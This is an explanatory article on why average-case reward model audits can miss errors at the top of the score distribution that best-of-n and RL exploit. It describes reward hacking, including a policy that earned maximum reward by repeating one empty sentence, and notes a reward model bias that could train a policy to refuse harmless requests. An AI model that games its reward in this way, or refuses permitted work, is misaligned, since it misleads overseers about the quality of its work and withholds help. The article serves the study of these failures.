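# Why average-case reward model audits can miss the tails that policy optimization finds

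## Reward models, how policies are optimized against them, and what an audit is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use reward models because the qualities they want in a chatbot, such as helpfulness or tact, have no formula, and because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. They collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to it, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is called the *policy*, and the *base policy* is the same model before any optimization against the reward model.

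Developers usually test a reward model before relying on it and report the result as an average over a fixed set of examples. Policy optimization then relies mostly on the highest scores, which are a small and unusual part of what the test measured.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the one they think is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable annotators disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may favour a confident but wrong answer, in which case the error is in the data before any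 model is trained on it.

The standard way of turning picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of response A winning against response B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and concludes that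 a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measure.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 may therefore mean different things on different prompts, and it is safest to compare scores within a prompt. The loss is also a mean over the pairs the developers sampled, so a kind of response that appears once in ten thousand draws contributes very little to it, however wrong its score.

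### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simpler method does not change the policy's weights. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n* selection, and n is its *search budget*. The reward model has no influence when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 its scores determine which response is kept and which 999 are discarded.

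Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. Because many rounds of this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, developers usually subtract a penalty for distance:

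objective = average score − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one draws many responses from the optimized policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the base policy, and averages the results. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy drops half of the base policy's responses, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If it keeps only a thousandth of them and scales up their probabilities to match, the divergence is 6.9 nats. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. Some theoretical work, such as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026),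 instead maximizes the score subject to a ceiling on the divergence. A small β or a high ceiling corresponds to a large search budget.

Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, although it changes no weights. Its KL divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and only about 10 at n = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to put their experiments on a common scale. However, reinforcement learning in their experiments required far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it deteriorate, and they advise against using nats to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

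### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that developers want the score to track. In ordinary RLHF nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments need a substitute. Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then measure the larger model's score, the "gold" reward, at every stage of optimization. They acknowledge that this design leaves out the errors that arise when human annotators choose an option that only appears to be what they wanted, as they sometimes do. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with checkable answers, where the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

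*Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls, a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in detail. Lambert distinguishes it from the similar problem of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but proxy reward was the wrong target.

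*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through the reward model's errors, at the expense of true reward. Formal definitions differ in what they count as hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if an increase in expected proxy reward can never lower expected true reward. When policies can assign any probabilities to responses, a proxy meets this standard only in trivial cases, such as when either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

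*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a reward function that correlates positively with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. Suppose true reward starts at 0.50, rises to 0.62 and then falls to 0.55. The policy is overoptimized, since a smaller search budget would have given a higher true reward, but this definition doesn't count it as hacking unless true reward falls below 0.50. Because the correlation is an average over the base policy's behaviour, any reward function that can count as hacked must look at least somewhat sound in an average-case test on that behaviour.

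### Errors that optimization can use

Every reward model makes mistakes, and many of them do little harm. The mildest are random errors unrelated to the response. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that adding fresh, zero-mean noise to each reward doesn't change the expected update in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. The noise does make individual updates more variable, so training needs more of them.

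Experiments with noisy checkers are consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard science questions with 30% random noise in the training signal. The best validation reward was 0.603 with noise, 0.600 without it, and 0.540 before training. Each setting had a single run, so the 0.003 difference isn't meaningful, but the absence of a large loss is informative. The paper explains this result algebraically. Noise at rate p multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2p, which shrinks it to 40% of its size at p = 0.3 but doesn't change its direction.

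When responses are selected by proxy reward, random noise makes true reward rise less than proxy reward, because a response can score well partly by luck. Gao and colleagues consider a score that is the sum of true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. In this model, true reward never falls as selection gets stronger. Since it did fall in their experiments, they infer that either the noise was not normally distributed or there was a different kind of error.

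They mainly suspect errors that follow a pattern. Suppose that longer answers are nearly always better in the training data. The reward model learns to score length highly, and continues to do so for answers far longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer helps. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the undeserved bonus for length is available on every prompt, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement with the user's stated opinions as another such feature, because raters tend to like it and the resulting reward models favor it whether or not the opinion is correct.

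The kind of error matters a great deal, even when the error rate is the same. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tested this in a setting where a model grades its own answers, with total noise held fixed. Errors that depended on the policy did substantially more damage than errors that did not, and undeserved rewards did much more damage than undeserved penalties. Correcting only some of the undeserved rewards helped more than correcting every undeserved penalty.

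A pattern alone does not make an error dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic graders, describes programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Training reward came out too high, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps because the policy had found no way to produce more of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors on responses with low proxy reward, or with low probability under the initial policy, have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training (the family that includes REINFORCE). To be exploitable, an error must therefore receive a high score and be reachable by the search. The second condition matters for any argument about rare errors because some are too rare for a given search to find.

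### Tails, and what an audit is for

Suppose we sort 10,000 responses to one prompt by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. The *quantile* of a response is the share of responses that score below it, so a response in the middle has a quantile of 0.5 and one that outscores 99% of the rest has a quantile of 0.99. The *tail* of a distribution is its rare, extreme end, here the highest scores. If ten of the responses are worthless but a quirk of the reward model makes it score them above all the others, they fill the quantiles from 0.999 upward.

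Ten worthless responses among 10,000 barely change an average. If the other 9,990 have a mean true reward of 0.60 and the ten have 0, the overall mean is 0.5994. A common test statistic is *rank accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Only one pair in 500 sets a worthless response against an ordinary one, so misranking those pairs lowers rank accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A random test set of 1,000 responses would contain none of the ten more than a third of the time.

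Best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever it draws at least one. If the policy produces them at this rate of one in a thousand, the chance of drawing at least one is 0.4% at n = 4, about 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top share δ of scores barely affects the results until n approaches 1/δ. Whether these ten responses matter therefore depends on how large n will be.

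An audit of a reward model helps a developer decide, before optimization, whether to optimize against the model and how hard. Gui and colleagues ask whether the reward model is exposed to this kind of failure and, if so, at what n. A useful answer is a cap on the search budget, or a finding that none is needed within the range tested. An unnecessary cap prevents improvement that more computing time would have produced, while a missed fault leads the developer to run extra search that makes the responses worse.

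Most audits are *average-case audits*, which summarize a reward model by its mean performance on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues explain that a good mean may not be enough, because the error that matters after optimization is the error on the responses that optimization selects, and those can be the ones the reward model overrates most. Yet a model that ranks ordinary responses well may well rank the best ones correctly too, and in Gui and colleagues' held-out tests, rank accuracy predicted trouble about as well as a statistic built from the top scores alone. It remains unclear when an average over ordinary responses predicts how true reward will change once the policy's output comes mainly from the top of the reward model's scores.

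## Audits that measure average degradation

A reward model can rank clean test pairs well and still depend on incidental wording. An auditor can check for this by altering the test inputs in ways that should not affect which response is better, then measuring how much worse the reward model does. *reWordBench* (2025) applies such changes to RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, and compares rank accuracy before and after. Accuracy fell substantially across reward models and kinds of change, often to below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The models' ranking also changed, so accuracy on clean pairs may not show which of two reward models is better.

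Rank accuracy changes only when a pair's order flips, though. If the better response's lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.1, the pair still counts as correct. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a *degradation statistic*, which measures how far the reward model's confidence in the better response falls, on average, over a whole test set. According to a plain-language summary that accompanied the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the aim is to help developers predict real-world failures. Reward hacking is one such failure, but the statistic's design limits what it can reveal about hacking.

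### How the statistic works

Each test item is a prompt with a better response and a worse one. The reward model's *confidence* on that pair is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, so if the better response scores 2 points higher, the confidence is 0.88. The auditor then perturbs the pair, for example by adding typos to the prompt, and computes the confidence again. If the lead falls to 1 point, the confidence is 0.73, and the difference for this pair is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15, where a positive difference means confidence fell. Because the calculation compares each pair with itself, it doesn't matter that some pairs are harder than others.

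The *effect size* combines these differences into one number:

effect size = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

If confidence falls by 0.05 on average, the effect size is 0.5 when the standard deviation of the differences is 0.10, but only 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.50. A small loss on nearly every pair can therefore produce a larger effect size than a severe loss on a few.

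The result could still be an accident of which pairs are in the test set. Multiplying the effect size by √N, where N is the number of pairs, gives the t statistic, and the auditor needs to know whether t is larger than chance would produce. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" would be interchangeable, and each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Reward Auditor therefore flips the signs at random, recomputes t, and repeats this B times. If c of the resulting values are at least as large as the observed t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). An ordinary t-test would assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, but Zang and colleagues found that this assumption failed for nearly every reward model under several perturbations.

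A reward model fails the audit only if the p-value is below the chosen significance level and the effect size is larger than the auditor considers tolerable.

Zang and colleagues use ten perturbations. Five imitate untidy user input by adding quotation marks, odd spacing, a random username, a random web link or typos to the prompt. The other five change the style of the responses, through synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation into another language, or translation combined with extra length and formatting.

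Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, even for a flawless reward model. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard remedy, limits the expected share of false alarms among the perturbations it flags. With ten tests and a 5% limit, it finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are at most 0.005 × k, and flags the perturbations with those p-values. Zang and colleagues divide the cutoff for each perturbation by the estimated probability that the perturbation has no effect. If k is 4, the ordinary cutoff is 0.02, and a perturbation with an estimated 50% chance of having no effect gets a cutoff of 0.04. This makes real effects easier to detect when they cluster in one group, such as the changes to responses.

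### What the audit found in 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 popular reward models, including some general-purpose chat models prompted to act as judges. The test pairs came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. On chat, all but four models had a significant loss of confidence under at least one perturbation. Translation caused a significant loss in 22 models, synonyms in 20, a random web link in 13 and quotation marks around the prompt in two. The table gives chat effect sizes for four of the models, with losses significant at the 5% level in bold.

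| Reward model | Quotation marks | Web link | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.131 | 0.046 | −0.037 | 0.043 | 0.102 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 0.047 | −0.117 | **0.906** | **0.266** | **0.458** |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −0.065 | **0.530** | −0.112 | **0.376** | **0.741** |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.067 | **0.255** | −0.489 | **0.449** | **0.549** |

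Changes to responses generally did more harm than changes to prompts. Zang and colleagues suspect that training has fitted many reward models to the particular styles and wordings of winning responses.

Most effects were small on mathematics and code but much larger on safety. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 had no significant loss on code. On safety prompts where the better response answers the user instead of refusing, it had significant losses under eight of the ten perturbations, and the effect size for translation was 1.106.

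The choice of test data also matters within a single domain. Extra length had almost no effect on internlm2-20b-reward's confidence in RM-Bench's chat pairs (−0.062) but a very large effect on its confidence in RewardBench's (0.971). A reward model that passes an audit on one set of chat prompts may therefore fail on another.

The audit assumes that a perturbation leaves the better response better, but one of the paper's examples of extra length violates this assumption. The original response correctly works out that if the first day of a month is a Monday, the twenty-third is a Tuesday. The longer version arrives at Wednesday, so a reward model should have less confidence in it.

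### The training study

To test whether the audit predicts training outcomes, Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk on RM-Bench's chat pairs. With each reward model, they trained two policies from the same fine-tuned Llama3-8B using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One policy trained in a clean environment, and the other trained on a pool of prompts that included perturbed ones, whose extra instructions steered it toward the altered response styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' responses to 100 prompts, under instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style. (The paper's appendix names GPT-4o as the judge, but its main text names GPT-5.) The outcome for each reward model was the perturbed policy's win rate against the clean one.

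The Spearman correlation between risk and win rate, which compares their rank orders, was −0.881. A value of −1 would mean that higher risk always went with a lower win rate. Reward models that lost more confidence in the audit generally produced policies that degraded more in a perturbed environment, which is good evidence that the statistic measures something that matters in training.

However, ten models from the two extremes cannot show how well the audit ranks the sixteen in between. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one, but the order within each group of five was random, the correlation would still average −0.76, and about one in ten such orderings would reach −0.88.

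Zang and colleagues chose the ten models for extreme risk scores, not for extreme changes in rank accuracy. This gave the risk score an advantage when they compared the two as predictors of the win rate. The change in accuracy under perturbation had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.47), and they conclude that the risk score is a far better predictor. A change in accuracy also differs from accuracy itself, which other researchers have compared directly with training results.

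The training also closely resembled the audit. The policies trained on chat prompts from RM-Bench, the benchmark that had supplied the risk scores, and the perturbed environment used the same kinds of perturbation as the audit.

The win rate's most important limit for detecting reward hacking is that it compares two policies trained on the same reward model. If both policies exploit a flaw in the reward model equally, their responses will be equally bad and the win rate will be near 50%, just as it would be for a reward model with no flaws. The study also reports only one win rate for each reward model, measured after one pass through the training data. It did not track true reward as optimization pressure rose, so it could not detect overoptimization. The study does show that the audit predicts robustness to perturbation, at least between clearly good and clearly bad reward models.

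### One bad pair in a thousand

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and under some perturbation one pair loses 0.9 of confidence and the other 999 lose nothing. The mean difference is 0.0009 and the standard deviation is about 0.028, so the effect size is about 0.03 and t is about 1. Flipping signs at random can change only the one nonzero difference, so half of the recomputed values of t are as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore about 0.5, and the reward model passes despite the fault.

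It would pass by the same margin if the one pair had lost 0.1 or 0.5. When a single pair loses an amount d, the mean is d/N and the standard deviation is about d/√N, so the effect size is about 1/√N whatever d is. More generally, if a share f of the pairs lose the same amount and the rest lose nothing, the effect size is √(f / (1 − f)). For the effect size to reach 0.2, nearly 4% of the pairs would have to lose that amount.

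Statistical significance can be easier to reach. If five of the 1,000 pairs had equal losses and the other 995 didn't change at all, the p-value would be about 0.03, because five random signs are all positive with probability 1/32. If the other 995 differences instead varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, five losses of 0.9 each would give a t-statistic of only about 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.11.

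Real test sets may also be much smaller. The accuracy changes Zang and colleagues report on RM-Bench chat are all multiples of 1/129, so that subset appears to have 129 pairs. If a fault affects one pair in a thousand, a random set of 129 pairs would contain no example of it 88% of the time.

### Lost confidence and inflated scores

Even a severe loss of confidence does not necessarily lead to reward hacking. Hacking requires inflated scores, because the policy gains proxy reward by producing more responses like the bad ones that the reward model overrates. Underrating a good response slows improvement, but gives the policy nothing to gain from producing more responses of that kind. This distinction is clearest when errors are rare, because only differences between scores matter, and underrating nearly all good responses amounts to overrating the bad ones.

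Reward Auditor's confidence measure cannot distinguish a drop in the better response's score from a rise in the worse one's. If the better response's lead falls from 2 to 1, confidence falls by 0.15 whether the better response lost a point or the worse one gained a point.

Some inflated scores don't show up in the audit at all. Suppose a good answer scores 2, a bad one scores 0, and Markdown formatting adds 3 points to any answer. When the audit formats both answers, they score 5 and 3. The lead is still 2 and the confidence is still 0.88, so the measured loss is zero. But a policy can produce both plain and formatted answers to the same prompt, and the formatted bad answer scores 3 while the plain good answer scores only 2.

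Confidence also levels off as the lead grows. A response that leads by 5 points already has a confidence of 0.993, and 5 more undeserved points would raise it by less than 0.007. The audit would not count that rise as a risk anyway, because Zang and colleagues deliberately test only for losses. They reason that a perturbation that raises confidence needs no remedy.

The audit's safety results give a reason to examine gains in confidence as well as losses. With longer responses, URM-LLaMa-3-8B lost confidence on prompts where the better response answers the user (effect size 0.670) and gained confidence on prompts where the better response is a refusal (−1.416). Both changes favour the refusal, so a single bias may cause both. A policy trained on this reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests at length, yet the audit treats the gain in confidence, which is half of the evidence for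 this bias, as harmless.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes an inflated score that perturbation tests did not reveal. The paper covers process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Only one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, went through both the perturbation tests and reinforcement learning. As a developer would hope, rephrasing a solution changed its reward by just 0.01 on average, while changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered the reward by 0.85.

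They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against this reward model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Within 100 steps, the reward had reached 1.0 and accuracy had dropped to 0%. The policy responded only with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model scores each step for mistakes, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so a sentence that makes no mathematical claim can get the maximum reward. Rephrasing or corrupting ordinary solutions would not produce that sentence, so the averages did not directly measure how the reward model would score it.

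A deliberate attack also failed to reveal this weakness. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the reward of flawed solutions, but on eight held-out solutions the 100-token string lowered this reward model's mean reward from 0.287 to 0.245. The training experiment favoured hacking, because such a small policy solves almost no AIME problems, which leaves few correct solutions to reward. Even so, the reward model had passed a fairly demanding test of whether an optimizer could inflate its scores.

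### The case for degradation audits

Despite these limits, degradation audits are worth running. They require no training run, and they need few new human judgements because the original preference should still hold after a change that preserves meaning. A developer can repeat them for every new version of a reward model. The paired test can detect small, consistent losses that never flip a preference, and the correction for multiple tests limits false alarms.

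Developers can also use the results to improve the reward model. In *reWordBench*, training a reward model to be robust to paraphrasing also made it more robust to other transformations. Such training may remove a weakness before any policy exploits it, even if the audit could not have predicted the search budget at which the weakness would start to matter.

Above all, these audits find systematic weaknesses, which an optimizer can use on many prompts. The weaknesses often occur together. Across the 26 models in Zang and colleagues' audit, the correlation between vulnerability to prompt changes and vulnerability to response changes was 0.47 on chat and 0.90 on safety prompts that call for a refusal. In the perturbation tests of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, removing the question altogether lowered the reward by only 0.07 on average. If a reward model depends so little on the question, one stock response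 might well earn a high reward on every problem.

Tiwari and colleagues found more direct evidence that optimization exploits sensitivity to style. Training a policy against a different model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, raised the mean reward on held-out problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. Wording that the reward model favoured therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. A degradation audit is designed to detect this kind of sensitivity, but it may need to include responses from optimized policies. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the reward from the larger 7B version of the model by only 0.02 on average. The difference in size makes the comparison inexact, but the same edit may lower the reward far more on optimized responses than on those in a standard test set.

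## How best-of-n selection reads the top of the score distribution

The case against relying on average-case audits has three premises:

1. Optimization takes its responses from the top of the reward model's score distribution.
2. Average-case audits give every part of that distribution equal weight.
3. A reward model's errors at the top can differ from its errors elsewhere.

If all three claims hold, an audit can pass a reward model that optimization will exploit. For best-of-n, a few lines of algebra prove the claim about selection and show how much an average can guarantee. How often real reward models err at the top of the score distribution is an empirical question.

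### The quantile identity

Suppose a developer draws n responses to a prompt from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Each response has a quantile, the share of the base policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. If no two responses share a score, a response's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all responses lie in the top tenth, and the same holds for any other fraction. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n quantiles are, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n, n u^(n−1), is the probability density of the winner's quantile.

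*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses this density to calculate the winner's expected reward when the same reward also does the selecting. When a proxy does the selecting, the calculation also needs the *calibration curve* Q(u), the average true reward of responses at quantile u. The draws are independent, so once we know the winner's quantile, the fact that it beat the others tells us nothing more about its true reward. The expected true reward at budget n is therefore

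V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du

Gui and colleagues, who credit the identity to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues, build their audit on it.

At n = 1 the weight is 1 at every quantile, so V(1) is the ordinary average. As n grows, the weight shifts toward higher quantiles. The selected response's mean quantile is n/(n + 1), which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses as the theoretical curve for its experiments. The table shows what share of selected responses comes from each part of the distribution.

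| n | Mean quantile | Bottom half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 6% | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.002% | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.985 | ~0 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | ~0 | ~100% | ~100% | 63% |

At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses score above the 99th percentile, and the chance that any given one scores in the bottom half is less than one in a billion billion.

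In the public response pools that Gui and colleagues analysed, the typical reward model had at least one tied score on 73% of prompts. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the identity still holds once each tied response is assigned the average true reward of its tied group.

### Rank accuracy and a budget of two

An audit that averages over a random sample of responses uses the same even weighting as V(1). Rank accuracy is a little closer to what selection does. Take a prompt with right and wrong answers, where a share p of responses are right and the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one with probability A. Best-of-two returns a right answer if both draws are right, or if exactly one is right and the reward model scores it higher:

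V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

If half the responses are right and the rank accuracy A on the policy's own responses is 0.8, best-of-two is right 65% of the time. For this kind of task, that rank accuracy determines the result exactly at n = 2, but not at n = 64. A response at the very top of the score distribution counts twice as much as in an ordinary average when n = 2, and 64 times as much when n = 64.

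Some benchmarks add a stricter measure. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 reward model configurations and reports both rank accuracy, which it calls pairwise accuracy, and best-of-N accuracy. To succeed on the stricter best-of-N measure, a model must rank the preferred response above every alternative for the same prompt. This is closer to best-of-n selection, but the alternatives come from the benchmark's fixed list, which is unlikely to include a policy's rarest responses.

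### Only the ranking of scores matters

The derivation uses only the order of the scores. If a developer doubles every score, or applies any other function that preserves the order, best-of-n returns the same responses and V(n) doesn't change.

Many audit statistics change when the scores change, even if the order of the responses stays the same. Doubling the scores, for example, raises the Bradley-Terry confidence in the higher-scoring response, so an audit based on confidence can report a difference between two reward models that would select identical responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, raise the same objection to mean squared error and propose measuring how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses is better. Like rank accuracy, that measure depends only on order, but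 it still gives equal weight to every pair that the base policy produces.

### When more draws make the result worse

Suppose true reward rises steadily with the score, from 0.4 at the bottom to about 0.8 at the 99th percentile, but the top 1% of responses exploit a flaw and average only 0.2. A random response then has an expected true reward of 0.594, compared with 0.600 if the steady rise had continued to the top. Best-of-n selection raises the expected true reward to 0.696 at n = 4 and 0.709 at n = 7, but it then falls to 0.510 at n = 64 and 0.200 at n = 1,000. The flaw lowers expected true reward by 0.28 at n = 64, nearly fifty times the 0.006 reduction for a random response.

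We can see why by asking what one more draw is worth:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in the calibration curve at quantile u. The new draw changes the selection only if it beats the current winner. It moves the selection past quantile u if it lands above u, which has probability 1 − u, and the current winner is below u, which has probability uⁿ. The expected true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old and new winners' quantiles.

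The weights uⁿ(1 − u) are never negative, so if Q never falls, an extra draw never lowers the expected true reward V(n). Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps. As n grows without limit, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the very top of the score distribution. If that value is below the overall average true reward, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than picking a response at random.

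*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of a downturn. The study used 512 stored responses from each of three language models to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. As n grew, the mean score of the selected responses increased, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The calibration curve must therefore turn down somewhere for all three language models, which could not be seen from the rising scores alone.

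The budget at which accuracy peaks roughly indicates where Q turns, because the weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). Gui and colleagues use this to interpret a test of the reward model Tulu-3 8B on competition mathematics. When the model scored answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 3 and was 0.06 lower by n = 256. They infer that Q turned near the 75th percentile, well outside the extreme tail. Rank accuracy was also poor in this condition, at 0.581 compared with 0.741 when the questions were included, so an average-case audit would have detected the problem.

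The rule can be badly wrong when Q drops sharply. In the invented example above, where the peak is at n = 7, the rule would put the turn near the 88th percentile, but the flaw begins at the 99th. Averaging over prompts can also produce a curve with several turns if easy prompts peak at one quantile and hard prompts at another, and a budget that suits the average may be too large for many individual prompts.

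### How much a hidden defect can matter

Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of scores. Their expected results at budget n can differ only through cases where at least one of the n draws lands in that top fraction. This gives a limit on the difference:

|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ (range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

With δ = 0.001 and true reward between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.06 at n = 64 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, while the overall averages can differ by at most 0.001. These limits match the chances of drawing a worthless response in the earlier example, but they apply to any defect of that size. The difference equals the limit at every n if the top 0.1% has a true reward of 1 under one reward model and 0 under the other.

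At n = 4 the limit is only 0.004, so a developer who will never use a larger n can ignore a defect this rare, whatever its nature. But halving the size of a defect roughly doubles the n at which it starts to matter, so testing up to a fixed n can't rule out problems at larger values. Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, another calibration curve gives almost the same results up to that point but has a V(n) that later settles at the average for random selection.

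A defect matters most at large budgets when it puts bad responses at the top. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward model labels each response as either right or wrong. Suppose 30% of responses are right. One reward model accepts every right response but also 10% of the wrong ones, so it mislabels 7% of all responses. A second accepts no wrong responses but rejects half of the right ones, so it mislabels 15%. An audit of average error would favour the first model, which is the better choice at n = 4, with 68% accuracy against 57%. At n = 16 the second is better, with 94% against 81%. As n grows further, the second model's accuracy approaches 100%, while the first's stays at 81% because only 81% of the responses it accepts are right.

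The paper concludes that rejecting right answers slows best-of-n but doesn't cap its accuracy. This is true only if the reward model accepts no wrong answers. If it does accept some, rejecting right answers lowers the accuracy ceiling from 81% to 68%, because right answers then make up a smaller share of the accepted answers.

### What an average does guarantee

An average can miss a defect at the top of the score distribution, but it still limits how much damage the defect can do at a given n. Best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response at least once in n attempts is at most n times its probability under the base policy. Selection therefore makes any response at most n times as likely.

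The exact multiplier depends only on ranks. Let F be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. If no two different responses have the same score, best-of-n returns the given response with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows. The response's probability under the base policy is F − F⁻. Schweisthal and colleagues divide one by the other and get a sum of n terms:

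multiplier = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and n. A very rare response at the top of the ranking gets a multiplier close to n, and one at the bottom gets a multiplier close to 0.

If no response becomes more than n times as likely, the mean absolute error of the reward model can't grow by more than a factor of n either:

mean error on selected responses ≤ n × mean error in the audit

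Suppose scores and true rewards both run from 0 to 1, and the audit finds a mean absolute error of 0.02. The mean absolute error on selected responses is then at most 0.08 at n = 4 and 0.32 at n = 16. At n = 64 the bound is 1.28, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

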